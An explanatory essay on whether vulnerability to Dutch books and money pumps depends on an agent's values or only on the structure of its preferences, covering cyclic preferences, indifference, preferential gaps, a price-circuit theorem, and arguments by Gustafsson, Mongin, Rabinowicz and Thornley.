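# Does exploitability by Dutch book depend on what an agent values or only on the trades it accepts?

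## What is being claimed, and three ways a losing trade can be acceptable

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they should choose, given their preferences and beliefs. An agent is exploitable in this sense if someone could offer it trades or bets that it would accept one by one but that together would certainly leave it worse off. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose whatever happens. A money pump is a sequence of trades after which the agent has paid for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use both to argue that some patterns of belief or preference are irrational. These arguments seem to need no premise about what anyone ought to want, since agents with very different aims would be open to the same scheme if their preferences had the same structure.

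The Dutch book is an older idea than the money pump. Frank Ramsey mentioned it almost in passing in 1926, when he wrote that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability "could have a book made against him by a cunning bettor" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*). Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes printed the first example of a money pump in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955) and credited it to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation.

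*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells the example as follows. A university has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 a year (contract A). The dean also has an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. When the dean offers to replace A with C for a $20 bribe, the candidate pays. He then pays another $20 to replace C with B, and another $20 to replace B with A. He now holds the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean is offering him C again.

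In the 1955 version, a cynical department head charges a "Mr. S." $25 for each swap between jobs. Davidson and colleagues mainly wanted to show that Mr. S. has no rational choice among the three jobs, since whichever he picks, he prefers another, and this point doesn't require a trader. Gustafsson doubts that they meant the story to show someone paying for what he could have kept for free, which is what later writers took from it.

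### Preferences, gaps and sourings

A preference ranks one option against another without saying how good either is by itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains. Gustafsson defines the other terms using a single relation, "at least as preferred as". If X is at least as preferred as Y, but Y is not at least as preferred as X, the agent prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y). If each is at least as preferred as the other, the agent is indifferent. If neither is, the agent has a preferential gap, which many writers call incomparability.

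Indifference and a gap look alike from outside because the agent has no preference in either case, but the agent responds differently to a small change in one of the options. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay about artificial agents on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two examples. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills is indifferent, so one extra bill in either pot settles the choice. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but they have a gap, so adding a dollar to the egg might not settle the choice.

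Davidson and colleagues had already raised this difficulty when they asked whether it makes sense to call the Venus de Milo better than *Don Giovanni*. They dealt with it by limiting their theory to sets of options that the agent can compare.

A souring of an option is a version that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. The souring of A is written A−; in the dean's office it is contract A with less money in the candidate's pocket. (The words "the agent cares about" let values into the definition from the start. Gustafsson grants that there is nothing irrational about freely losing money if you don't prefer having more of it.)

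Preferences are cyclic when strict preferences form a loop, like the candidate's preferences for A over B, B over C, and C over A. Intransitive preferences are a wider class. For example, an agent that is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but prefers A to C, has intransitive preferences without a strict cycle.

In a simple Dutch book, someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. He spends $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather. Armendt's *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* adds the condition that the bettor on the other side knows the odds the agent has announced but has no information about the world that the agent lacks. Gustafsson sets a similar condition for money pumps, that the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance. Without conditions like these, the result would mean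 little, because a trader with inside information can take money from anybody.

People often use "Dutch book" and "money pump" interchangeably. A reader commenting on *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, a post about the ethics of creating people, suggested that in more standard usage the gambles in a Dutch book come all at once, while the trades in a money pump come one after another.

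### The order of the quantifiers

The claim is that if an agent's preferences have a given pattern, then whatever the options in that pattern are, there is some possible set of trades such that the agent would accept each one and end up with a sure loss.

The "there is" has to come last because the exploiter looks at the agent's preferences first and then designs trades to fit them. The claim doesn't require a single list of offers to exploit every such agent, let alone every agent. If the dean had made his offers to a candidate who cared only about salary, that candidate would have paid $20 for a contract worth $1,000 more and then refused to trade it away.

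Values look irrelevant because the candidate's pattern of preferences can arise from quite different concerns. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar for his health. He can taste the difference between one and three, and there he prefers three. So he prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. A committed democrat who prefers whatever most people prefer can have the same pattern. If a third of the people rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and so does the democrat.

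Writers differ a great deal on which patterns the claim covers, and some go much further than cycles. The appendix to *There are no coherence theorems* collects passages, mostly from writing on AI safety, claiming that any agent that fails to maximise expected utility is liable to lose things it values for nothing. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives every outcome a number, weights the numbers by probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. The essay argues that none of the theorems usually cited for this claim establishes it. The best known, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, is that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, which has nothing to do with exploitation. The Dutch book theorem does concern exploitation, but it constrains only beliefs, not preferences. The Complete Class Theorem, a result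 about policies for acting on observations, rules out a policy if some alternative does better in at least one set of circumstances and worse in none, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and have no gaps.

Rohin Shah proved a small theorem in the comments. If an agent can name a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and no sequence of switches can pump it for money, then its preferences contain no three-step cycle. The essay's author accepted the proof but replied that it covers only cycles. Shah had already pointed out that an agent with a price for every switch has no gaps in its preferences, so the theorem assumes completeness. The claim therefore seems to be proven for cycles, given assumptions that can be listed, but still a matter of argument for gaps.

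### Possible trades and likely trades

A set of trades can be possible without anyone ever offering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books notes that an agent with incoherent beliefs may never meet a clever bookmaker, and can decline to bet if it does. If a bookmaker took the other side of the same bets, the agent would be guaranteed a gain.

Defenders of these arguments mostly accept this. *Money-Pump Arguments* concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational, not that they tend to have bad effects, and its argument against them doesn't assume that pump situations are likely. To get from a merely possible loss to irrationality, Gustafsson relies on the further principle that if a combination of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation. The rationale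 is that whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on which situation it happens to be in.

Not everyone accepts a step of that kind. *A new (?) sort of Dutch Book argument* (2018), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, is about beliefs, but its objection also applies here. Suppose your degrees of belief would require you, in one sort of decision problem, to choose an option that is certain to turn out worse than another you could have had. According to the post, this is not bad enough to show that the beliefs are irrational without also considering what they lead you to do in other problems and how likely you are to face this one.

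This looks like a real disagreement about rationality, but it doesn't affect the existence claim. Both sides can agree that the losing trades exist in theory and still disagree about how much that should bother anyone.

### "Regardless of the utilities"

A common way to put the claim is that the exploitation works regardless of the agent's utilities. Taken literally this can't be right, because the agents in question have no utilities to disregard. A utility function represents an agent's preferences if it gives the higher number to whichever of two options the agent prefers. For the candidate that would require

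u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

and no number is greater than itself. Gaps defeat a utility function too, for a different reason. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. If the egg and the album got different numbers the agent would have a preference, and if they got the same number an extra dollar would create one.

So the phrase must mean "regardless of what the options are and how strongly the agent prefers one to another." That claim is plausible for cyclic preferences. The strength of the candidate's preference for C over A limits how much the dean can charge for that swap. Whether he can charge anything depends only on whether some sum is small enough that the candidate would still prefer C after paying it, and Gustafsson takes it as a requirement of rationality that there always is one. A candidate with weak preferences would therefore still lose money, though perhaps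 pennies rather than thousands.

Davidson and colleagues stated explicitly that their conditions for a rational ranking were purely formal and implied no particular values. They pointed out that mountains ordered by height and cars ordered by price satisfy the same conditions.

### Why the agent says yes

The usual reply to the suggestion that an agent could stay safe by refusing every trade that does it no good is that no single trade in the scheme has to benefit the agent on its own. This reply treats three situations as one, though they have rather little in common.

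In the dean's office, the candidate *prefers* every trade he makes. He would rather have C and be $20 poorer than have A, and the same goes for the other two swaps. Strictly speaking, the usual answer is false of this money pump, the most famous one, because he considers each swap an improvement and loses only over the whole series. This kind of pump relies on strict preference cycles. It also requires him to judge each swap as if it were the last choice he would ever make, which decision theorists call myopic choice.

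Sometimes the agent merely has nothing against the trade. Each bet in a textbook Dutch book, for example, has an expected value of zero at the agent's own odds, so the agent has no reason to take or refuse it. *Money pumping*, a post on the mathematics of these schemes, describes an easy way to exploit an indifferent agent. The trader adds a tiny trinket to each neutral deal to make it attractive, then recovers the trinkets later. This can fail when the agent has a preferential gap between the options, because a small bonus need not settle the choice across a gap. Pumps that run across gaps are therefore usually non-forcing, which means the agent's preferences permit every losing choice but don't require all of them, as they would in a forcing pump.

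Only in the third case does the agent accept a trade that it would count as a loss if taken alone, and it does so because of what would follow if it refused. In what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the agent is first offered A− in exchange for A, which means paying for what it already has. If an agent with cyclic preferences can foresee the later offers and predict that it would end up with B by refusing, it pays at once, because it prefers A− to B.

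*Money pumping* defines a money pump as a series of trades that are each neutral or advantageous to the agent. If that means each trade taken by itself, the Upfront Money Pump does not qualify. It does qualify on Gustafsson's definition, which requires only that the agent end up paying for something it could have kept for free. The choice of definition affects which agents count as exploitable. A cyclic agent that looks ahead escapes the dean, since it can see where his three offers lead, but the Upfront Money Pump still catches it.

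## How a cycle of strict preferences becomes a certain loss

A money pump is easiest to build against a myopic agent, one who treats each offer as the last it will get. Suppose such an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts out with A. The letters can stand for contracts, as in the dean's office, or for dice, which Gustafsson mentions. With dice, the cycle can arise without anyone misjudging the odds. Suppose die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two of the die's six faces. A rolls higher than B in 20 of the 36 possible results, B beats C in 20, and C beats A in 20. A gambler who always prefers whichever of two dice is more likely to beat the other therefore has cyclic preferences.

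A trader makes her three offers in turn.

| She holds | The trader offers | Her preference |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | C ≻ A |
| C | B | B ≻ C |
| B | A for a small fee, which leaves her with A− | A− ≻ B |

She accepts all three trades, and each time she strictly prefers what she gets to what she gives up. She ends up with die A and less money, though she could have kept A and all her money by sending the trader away. The trader never offered her A− directly in exchange for A. She would have refused that trade, but the three she accepted have the same result.

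The dean took a bribe at every step, but one fee is enough to guarantee a loss, as long as it is small enough that the agent still prefers A− to B. If she ranks the dice the same way after losing a few dollars, she will swap A for C again, and the trader can continue until her money runs out. *Money pumping* calls this a "strong money pump", a scheme that brings both sides back to the assets they started with, apart from the fee. A "weak money pump" only puts the agent where she would have been without trading, perhaps after a lottery draw in the meantime, so the trader can't simply repeat it.

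### Adding up the prices

In the dice example, one cycle leads to a loss. A more general result uses prices instead of preferences, and its proof is short.

Let w(X,Y) be the most the agent would pay to swap X for Y. If the agent would have to be paid to make the swap, w(X,Y) is negative, so −20 means that it wants at least $20. Assume that w(X,Y) doesn't change with the money the agent has already spent. Now suppose that each option has a number u, which can be thought of as its value in dollars, such that for every pair of options

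w(X,Y) ≤ u(Y) − u(X).

In other words, the agent never pays more for a swap than it gains in u. Take any circuit of swaps that starts at X₁, goes through X₂ and so on to Xₙ, and returns to X₁. The most the agent would pay along the way is

w(X₁,X₂) + … + w(Xₙ,X₁) ≤ [u(X₂) − u(X₁)] + … + [u(X₁) − u(Xₙ)] = 0.

The right-hand side is zero because every u appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so a trader who leads this agent round a circuit of trades can't make a profit. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois prove the same result for routes through a network, with lengths in place of payments.

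The converse also holds. Suppose there are finitely many options and no circuit has a positive total. Pick any option S, and let u(Y) be the largest total the agent would pay along any path of swaps from S to Y. A largest total exists because any path that visits an option twice contains a circuit, and removing that circuit can't lower the path's total, since the circuit's own total isn't positive. So we only need to consider paths without repeats, and there are finitely many of those.

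These numbers satisfy the inequality. Adding the swap from X to Y to the best path from S to X gives a path to Y with a total of u(X) + w(X,Y). The best path to Y has at least this total, so u(Y) ≥ u(X) + w(X,Y), which rearranges to the inequality above.

The result appears in several fields. Teo and Vohra (2003), in *Afriat's Theorem and Negative Cycles*, call it standard in the study of networks, where the numbers come from shortest paths instead of highest payments. They use it to prove a theorem about consumers' purchases. Bartz, Bauschke and Gao (2025) trace a version in convex analysis to Rockafellar in 1966 and credit Rochet with one of the extensions to arbitrary real-valued costs.

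"Real-valued" matters because some people won't make certain swaps at any price. With finitely many options, the proof still works if paths may start anywhere, because no trader can complete a circuit through a refused swap and the proof can ignore those circuits. With infinitely many options, the construction still works if every swap has a finite price, because the price of swapping back from Y to S limits the total the agent would pay along any path from S to Y. Without a way back, there may be no limit. For example, an agent might pay up to $1 to swap X for Z₁, up to $2 to swap X for Z₂, and so on, swap any of the Zs for Y at no charge, and refuse every other swap. This agent has no circuits, so nobody can pump it, but u(Y) would have to exceed u(X) by more than any finite amount. *A Rockafellar-type theorem for non-traditional costs* (2020) replaces the condition on circuits with a stronger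 one on paths to deal with cases like this.

### What the strength of the preferences changes

Some invented prices show how the result applies to the gambler. Suppose she would pay at most $50 to swap A for C, $40 to swap C for B, and $30 to swap B for A. At exactly $50 she would be indifferent about the first swap, so the trader charges a little less than each maximum, say $49, $39 and $29. She pays $117 and has die A again. No set of values for the dice fits her prices. It would need

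u(C) − u(A) ≥ 50, u(B) − u(C) ≥ 40, and u(A) − u(B) ≥ 30,

and adding these up gives 0 ≥ 120.

If her maximum prices were 5 cents, 4 cents and 3 cents, the most the trader could take in one round would be just under 12 cents. If they were $50, $40 and one cent, it would be just under $90.01. One very weak preference doesn't protect her, because the sum of positive prices is always positive. She could avoid the loss only if at least one price were negative. If she required at least $90 to swap B for A, the prices around the circuit would add up to 50 + 40 − 90 = 0, and (with matching prices for the reverse swaps) the construction would give A, C and B the values 0, 50 and 90. But then she would no longer prefer A to B, so her preferences would no longer form a cycle.

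A loss of 12 cents may seem too small to prove anything, and Burros objected in 1974 that money pumps need only lead to negligible losses. Gustafsson replies that any payment for something one could have kept for free is enough, because the sign of irrationality is the exploitation, not the amount lost. That seems right if the question is whether her preferences are rational, but how much she should worry about meeting such a trader depends on whether she would lose 12 cents or $120.

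A circuit can also have a positive total when the agent's preferences among the options contain no cycle. Suppose someone would pay up to $50 to swap die A for die B but, once he had B, would accept as little as $30 to swap back. He prefers B to A throughout. A trader can still sell him the swap to B for $49 and pay him $31 to return to A, for a profit of $18. The cycle is in his preferences over dice and money taken together. Economists find the same difference in purchase records. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference with optimal transport* that the condition for having no money pump is stronger than the usual test for whether a utility function can explain the purchases.

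This example also shows why the prices must not change with money already spent. Suppose he quoted both prices with $100 in his pocket. After paying $50 for the swap to B, he has only $50 left and might want the full $50 back before he would part with B. The trader would then not make the $20 profit that the quoted prices imply, and the man's preferences over dice and money may be consistent. A strict cycle among the options themselves does not require fixed prices. If the gambler prefers A to B, B to C and C to A however much money she has, she will pay something for each swap, so the trader makes money even if the prices change.

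### Longer cycles

The same argument works with more than three options. Suppose an agent prefers A₁ to A₂, A₂ to A₃, and so on down to Aₙ, and also prefers Aₙ to A₁. The trader offers the options in reverse order. The agent starts with A₁ and swaps it for Aₙ, then swaps that for Aₙ₋₁, and so on until it holds A₂. The trader then offers A₁ in exchange for A₂ and a small fee. The agent strictly prefers making each of the n trades to refusing it.

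If an agent has a strict preference between every two options, ruling out cycles of three also rules out longer cycles, because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. To see why, consider the first three options in a longer cycle. If the agent prefers A₃ to A₁, these three form a cycle. If it prefers A₁ to A₃, leaving out A₂ gives a cycle one step shorter, and the same reasoning applies again. But an agent that is indifferent between some options can have a cycle of four without a cycle of three. For example, it can prefer A₁ to A₂, A₂ to A₃, A₃ to A₄, and A₄ to A₁, while being indifferent between A₁ and A₃ and between A₂ and A₄. Rohin Shah's theorem about agents with a price for every switch rules out only three-step cycles, whereas the result about circuits covers cycles of every length.

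### When the agent is indifferent

Preferences can also be intransitive without a strict cycle. Suppose the coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar stops worrying about his health and cares only about taste. Let A now be a cup with three lumps, B a cup with one and C a cup with two. He still prefers three lumps to one, but he is indifferent in the other two cases:

A ≻ B, B ∼ C, C ∼ A.

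This pattern is common in real people. Mongin notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012) that psychologists have found plenty of evidence for it and often explain it by thresholds in perception.

The standard money pump doesn't work reliably on this man. He has A, and the trader offers him C, which he has no reason to accept or refuse. The same is true of the swap from C to B. He wants only the last trade, from B to A−, and he can't make it unless he holds B. If he keeps what he has whenever he is indifferent, he never reaches that trade.

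The trader can fix this by adding a small bonus, here a cent, to each of the two neutral swaps. If he would pay up to 50 cents to have three lumps instead of one, the trader can charge 49 cents for the last swap and come out 47 cents ahead. The prices w(A,C) and w(C,B) are zero and w(B,A) is 50 cents, so the total around the circuit is positive even though he strictly prefers only one of the trades.

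*Money pumping* proves that an agent whose preferences have no gaps is immune to strong money pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive. In the proof, a trade is acceptable even if the agent is indifferent to it. If transitivity fails, there are options such that X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y at least as preferred as Z, but X is not at least as preferred as Z. Since the agent has no gaps, it must prefer Z to X, which closes the loop. The post also claims that an agent is immune to pumps in which it strictly prefers every trade if and only if its strict preferences are transitive. The "only if" half of this claim is false as stated. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between C and A has intransitive strict preferences, yet it has no loop of strict preferences to exploit, so the trader needs the bonus here too.

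The bonus rests on an assumption, which is easier to see when Gustafsson puts the repair in terms of sourings. He starts from the coffee drinker's preferences and derives a strict cycle in four steps:

- Since the man prefers A to B, there is a souring of A that he still prefers to B: A ≻ A− ≻ B.
- Since he is indifferent between C and A, and A− is worse than A, he prefers C to A−.
- So there is a souring of C that he still prefers to A−: C ≻ C− ≻ A−.
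- Since he is indifferent between B and C, and C− is worse than C, he prefers B to C−.

He therefore prefers B to C−, C− to A−, and A− to B, and the standard pump works on those three options. The second and fourth steps use the principle that if someone is indifferent between X and Y, and prefers Y to a soured version of it, he prefers X to that version. But this principle is a special case of transitivity, which the argument was supposed to establish.

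Someone who rejects transitivity might well reject the special case. In an example that Gustafsson takes from Restle, a person chooses between a free trip to Austin, a free trip to Boston, and the same Boston trip for $1. She might be indifferent between Austin and either Boston option, while preferring the free Boston trip to the one that costs $1. A one-cent bonus wouldn't reliably get her to trade Boston for Austin.

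Gustafsson replies that indifference that survives small losses and gains behaves just like a preferential gap, so a money pump against gaps would also work against her. This avoids begging the question, but it makes the case against her depend on the argument about gaps, which is more controversial than the one about cycles. For an agent that prefers A to B and B to C and is indifferent between C and A, he has another argument with a weaker assumption, that improving one of two options the agent is indifferent between doesn't make it worse than the other. But that argument needs an agent who looks ahead, and it doesn't work for the coffee drinker, who has only one strict preference.

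### Replacing the options with lotteries

In 2010 Gustafsson published a different repair, which needs no bonus. The trader deals in lotteries over the options instead of the options themselves. Suppose a roulette wheel has three colours, and each lottery gives the man one of the three cups of coffee depending on which colour the wheel stops on.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | A | B | C |
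| Lottery 2 | B | C | A |
| Lottery 3 | C | A | B |

On red, lottery 1 gives him A and lottery 2 gives him B, and he prefers A. On blue and green, he is indifferent between their outcomes. Lottery 1 is therefore better in one case and no worse in the others, so he should prefer it to lottery 2. For the same reason, he should prefer lottery 2 to lottery 3 because of green, and lottery 3 to lottery 1 because of blue. His single strict preference for A over B has led to three strict preferences that form a cycle. The trader can now swap him from lottery 1 to lottery 3, then to lottery 2, and back to lottery 1 for a fee.

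The construction also works for loops of any length that have at least one strict preference and indifference at all the remaining steps. With n options, the trader uses n events and n lotteries, and shifts each row by one place.

The argument depends on a dominance principle: an agent should prefer one gamble to another if it gives something at least as preferred in every event, and something strictly preferred in some event with a positive probability. The Austin and Boston case isn't a counterexample to this principle, so using it doesn't simply assume what a defender of those preferences denies. Mongin doesn't question the principle, though he observes that the only version everyone endorses is a weaker one, which requires the gamble to be better in every event. His two objections are about whether the trader can always find suitable lotteries.

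One objection is that the man may not believe the wheel is fair, even if the trader announces that it is. If he is certain that it will never stop on red, he loses his reason to prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, and the cycle breaks. Mongin calls what is left a well-behaved ordering, with lottery 2 above lottery 3 and lottery 3 above lottery 1. That seems too generous, because the only difference he cares about between lotteries 1 and 2 depends on an event he thinks impossible, so he should be indifferent between them. His preferences would no longer form a strict cycle, but they would still be intransitive.

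Mongin thinks the other objection is more fundamental. How someone ranks the options may depend on which event occurs. In Mongin's example, a rock climber is choosing between Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633) and Gran Paradiso (4,061) for a climb in a year's time, and doesn't know how fit he will be. He will be indifferent between all three if his ability is excellent, because they will be equally dull, or if it is mediocre, because they will be equally horrendous. If his ability is fair, he will care only when the heights are far enough apart, so he will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso but be indifferent between either of them and Monte Rosa. Lotteries that depend on his ability therefore produce just one strict preference. His preferences among the lotteries have the same pattern as his preferences among the mountains, so the trader has gained nothing. Mongin shows that the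 trader needs at least three strict preferences, counted across all the events.

The trader could use a roulette wheel instead of the climber's fitness. Mongin replies that a full description of the climber's uncertainty must include both the colour and his ability. That makes nine possible states. "Red" covers three of them, and his ranking of the mountains varies among those three. Mongin concludes that the climber has no definite preferences given red.

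The strength of this reply depends on what the climber meant when he said he preferred Mont Blanc, and Mongin allows two readings. The climber may have assumed that his ability would be fair. In that case he has since become uncertain about something that affects his ranking, and the trader can't rely on what he said before. Or his stated preferences may already have been an average over the different levels of ability. If so, and if the colour of the wheel gives him no evidence about his fitness, he should have the same averaged preferences on red as on blue or green. The dominance principle in Gustafsson's 2022 book compares what each gamble gives in an event even when that is itself uncertain, so it seems to apply to him. The reply then looks much weaker, unless he also cares about colours.

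Mongin concludes that the lottery argument is valid but limited in scope. He makes the same criticism of an earlier attempt by Schumm, which used nine objects ranked along three dimensions and required the agent to be intransitive in the same way along each. Both cases bear on the claim that exploitation works whatever an agent values. With a strict cycle, the trader needs to know only the order of the preferences and a price. To turn one strict preference and two indifferences into a strict cycle, the trader may also need to know whether the agent cares about a one-cent bonus or about the event that decides the lottery.

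The proof about circuits doesn't depend on what the options are, so it applies to dice, jobs and cups of coffee alike. It does assume that there is something the agent minds giving up, since otherwise w(X,Y) wouldn't measure a loss. It also assumes that the agent would give up the same amount for a swap whatever offers might follow, which is true of a myopic agent but not necessarily of others. *On money pumps* (2001) formally defines invulnerability to money pumps and shows that behaviour can meet the definition without satisfying any of the standard consistency assumptions.

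## Trades the agent permits but does not prefer

The gambler with the three dice preferred every swap she made, but an agent can also lose money through swaps it has no preference about. Suppose a woman owns a Fabergé egg (A) and has a preferential gap between the egg and her lost wedding album (B). Adding a dollar to either one, or taking a dollar away, doesn't make her prefer one to the other. A trader who has found the album offers it to her in exchange for the egg. If she agrees, he offers the egg back in exchange for the album and a dollar, which would leave her with A−, the egg less a dollar.

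Suppose an agent has an egg and can swap it for an album, then swap the album for the same egg minus a dollar. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg, or the egg minus a dollar to the album, so she has no reason to want either swap. But neither swap goes against her preferences, and if she makes both, she ends up with the egg she started with and a dollar less.

Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump and traces it to the philosopher Ruth Chang. It is a non-forcing pump, because the woman could refuse either swap without acting against any of her preferences. (Strictly, he thinks that choices across a gap are neither permitted nor irrational, but he says the distinction makes no difference to his argument.)

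Whether she loses depends on how she picks when she has no preference. If she tosses a fair coin at each offer, she keeps the egg half the time, gets the album a quarter of the time, and gets A− a quarter of the time. An exploiter therefore has only a one-in-four chance of taking a dollar from her, not the certainty that the exploitation claim requires. The trader also runs a risk, since a quarter of the time he merely exchanges an album for an egg, which he may not want to do. Gustafsson accepts that this makes non-forcing pumps implausible as exploitation schemes.

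A patient trader could do better by repeating his offers. Suppose he offers to swap his album for her egg whenever she has the egg, and to swap back for a dollar whenever she has the album, and she tosses a coin to decide each time. She avoids paying only if she accepts at most one offer. Over ten offers the chance of that is 11 in 1,024, so he will almost certainly get at least a dollar. This assumes that the gap stays open as she gets poorer and that she keeps choosing by coin toss. If she instead accepted every swap her preferences allowed, she would certainly pay on the second offer. Her preferences and values are the same in both cases, but her rule for choosing is different.

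### How a gap differs from indifference

If gaps and indifference always led to the same choices, this pump would not apply specifically to agents with gaps. Gustafsson points out that replacing every indifference of an expected utility maximiser with a gap would then make the agent no easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that at least one of the two options can be made worse in some way without removing the gap.

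Aumann gives an example in which it seems natural to have no preference between two options. Someone prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is the likely result, and prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. There needn't be an exact probability at which her preference switches. She may have no preference over some range of probabilities, and within that range a slightly higher chance of coffee makes no difference.

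Philosophers often use small changes like these to argue that gaps exist. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) show that the usual version, which improves one option slightly, is one of three related arguments, and derive the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only if the underlying relation is complete. The egg example shows how completeness could cause trouble, because if the woman were indifferent where she now has gaps, her preferences would be intransitive, like those of the traveller choosing between Austin and Boston.

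Gustafsson next makes a substantive assumption, that rationality requires the insensitivity to be symmetrical. If the woman still has no preference after the egg loses a dollar, some loss on the album must also leave her without one. He argues that a gap reflects some perplexity about how the two things compare, and if that perplexity can persist after a small loss on one side, it should be able to persist after a small loss on the other. That seems reasonable for eggs and albums, but it is harder to apply when one of the options is never existing, which may have no worse version. He sets that case aside by limiting the theory to outcomes the agent could actually face.

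### From a permitted loss to an irrational choice

Gustafsson thinks something can be wrong even if the woman isn't forced into a loss. He assumes that a rational agent who knows all the offers in advance won't pay for something she could have kept for free. The woman violates this requirement if she makes both swaps. He then argues that at least one of her two choices must have been irrational, unless her beliefs or preferences already were. Nobody chooses a whole sequence at once, so a requirement that ruled out the sequence but none of the choices in it would never guide her.

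He argues that the second swap can't be the mistake, because by then she no longer has the egg and has no preference between the album and A−. This step relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what can still be reached from it. So the mistake must be the first swap. And because the rationality of a choice can't depend on what she will do later, he concludes that the first swap is a mistake even if she would have gone on to keep the album.

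The result is a precautionary rule that she shouldn't give up the egg for a later choice between A− and something she doesn't prefer to A−. This seems to help her at first, because by following it she refuses the first swap and keeps both her egg and her dollar.

The rule doesn't protect her from every non-forcing pump. In one that Gustafsson credits to Peter Hammond, she first picks which of two choices to face later. One is between the egg and the album less a dollar, and the other is between the album and the egg less a dollar. Whichever she picks, she might end up with an item less a dollar when she could have had the same item without losing the dollar. If she then tosses a coin, the chance of a loss is one in two, but the trader might merely swap one item for the other.

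Gustafsson builds a forcing pump that uses the rule of precaution against the woman. In his Precaution Money Pump, she starts with the egg and knows that the trader will make up to four offers.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg, $1 poorer | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Egg, $2 poorer | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Album | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Album, $1 poorer | Egg |

She reasons backwards from offer 4, where she has a gap between the two results and so might choose either. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with the album less $1, when she could have had the album, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the album. Precaution requires her to accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between the egg less $2 and the album. Assuming she still has a gap between those, she might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave her with the egg less $2, when she could have had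 the egg less $1, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the egg less $1. So she accepts offer 1 and pays a dollar, though she could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

Gustafsson adds that if the gaps survive larger losses, the trader can extend the scheme backwards until the first payment is ruinous.

It may seem strange that she pays anything, since she can see that refusing every offer would leave her with the egg without ever going against her preferences. She pays only because she can't rule out that she will later choose badly, although nothing in her preferences gives her a reason to. If she were certain that she would keep the egg at offer 4, the precaution would seem pointless.

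Gustafsson considers someone who is certain how she will break a later tie. He replies that her certainty can't undermine the derivation of the rule, because the derivation assumes nothing about what she believes she will do. The claim that it would be irrational to break her own tie-breaking rule would undermine the derivation, but that claim contradicts Decision-Tree Separability. This reply identifies the point of disagreement, though it also means that the forcing pump is no more secure than that principle.

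Włodek Rabinowicz has challenged a different step, the inference from an irrational sequence to an irrational choice. Suppose the woman is undecided between two complete rankings:

B ≻ A ≻ A− and A ≻ A− ≻ B.

The first ranking favours swapping the egg for the album, and the second favours swapping the album for A−. Yet both rank A− below A, so making both swaps is irrational. Gustafsson replies that the example as stated relies on myopic choice. Rabinowicz suggested amending it so that the woman wrongly expects to keep the album, but Gustafsson answers that the irrationality of the sequence still wouldn't guide her away from it at any moment.

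That answer is weaker because she knows both offers in advance. She can see before the first swap that making both is worse than making neither on either ranking, and decide not to make both. The question is whether that decision should still affect her choice when the second offer arrives.

### Remembering what one has turned down

Elliott Thornley, who wrote the essay on coherence theorems, thinks that it can count. He asks whether advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, not whether rationality requires them. He proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is less preferred than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, after giving up the egg for the album, the woman would refuse A−, because she prefers the egg to A−. Thornley later derived the policy from a more general rule, which he named the Caprice Rule after Brian Weatherson's rule for agents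 with several probability functions.

An agent that can keep what it has at every swap in a series needs only a memory and transitive strict preferences to follow this policy. At the start it has turned nothing down. Suppose that it later holds H, which is not worse than anything it has turned down, and the trader offers it X.

- If it prefers X to H, it accepts. X can't be worse than some T it has turned down, because then T ≻ X ≻ H, and H would have been worse than T.
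- If it doesn't prefer X to H, it can keep H. It may also accept X, provided that X is not worse than H or anything it turned down earlier.

Either way, what the agent now holds is not worse than anything it has turned down, and the same reasoning applies to the next offer. So it never pays for something it could have kept for free, and it never has to refuse an offer it prefers.

In some schemes, such as Hammond's, a single choice cuts off several later options. The options the agent has "turned down" then have to include those it could have reached by the other route, and the agent needs foresight as well as memory. Thornley's proof covers these cases by assuming that the agent knows which trades are coming and can predict its later choices. The agent therefore doesn't enter a position where everything available is worse than something it gave up to get there.

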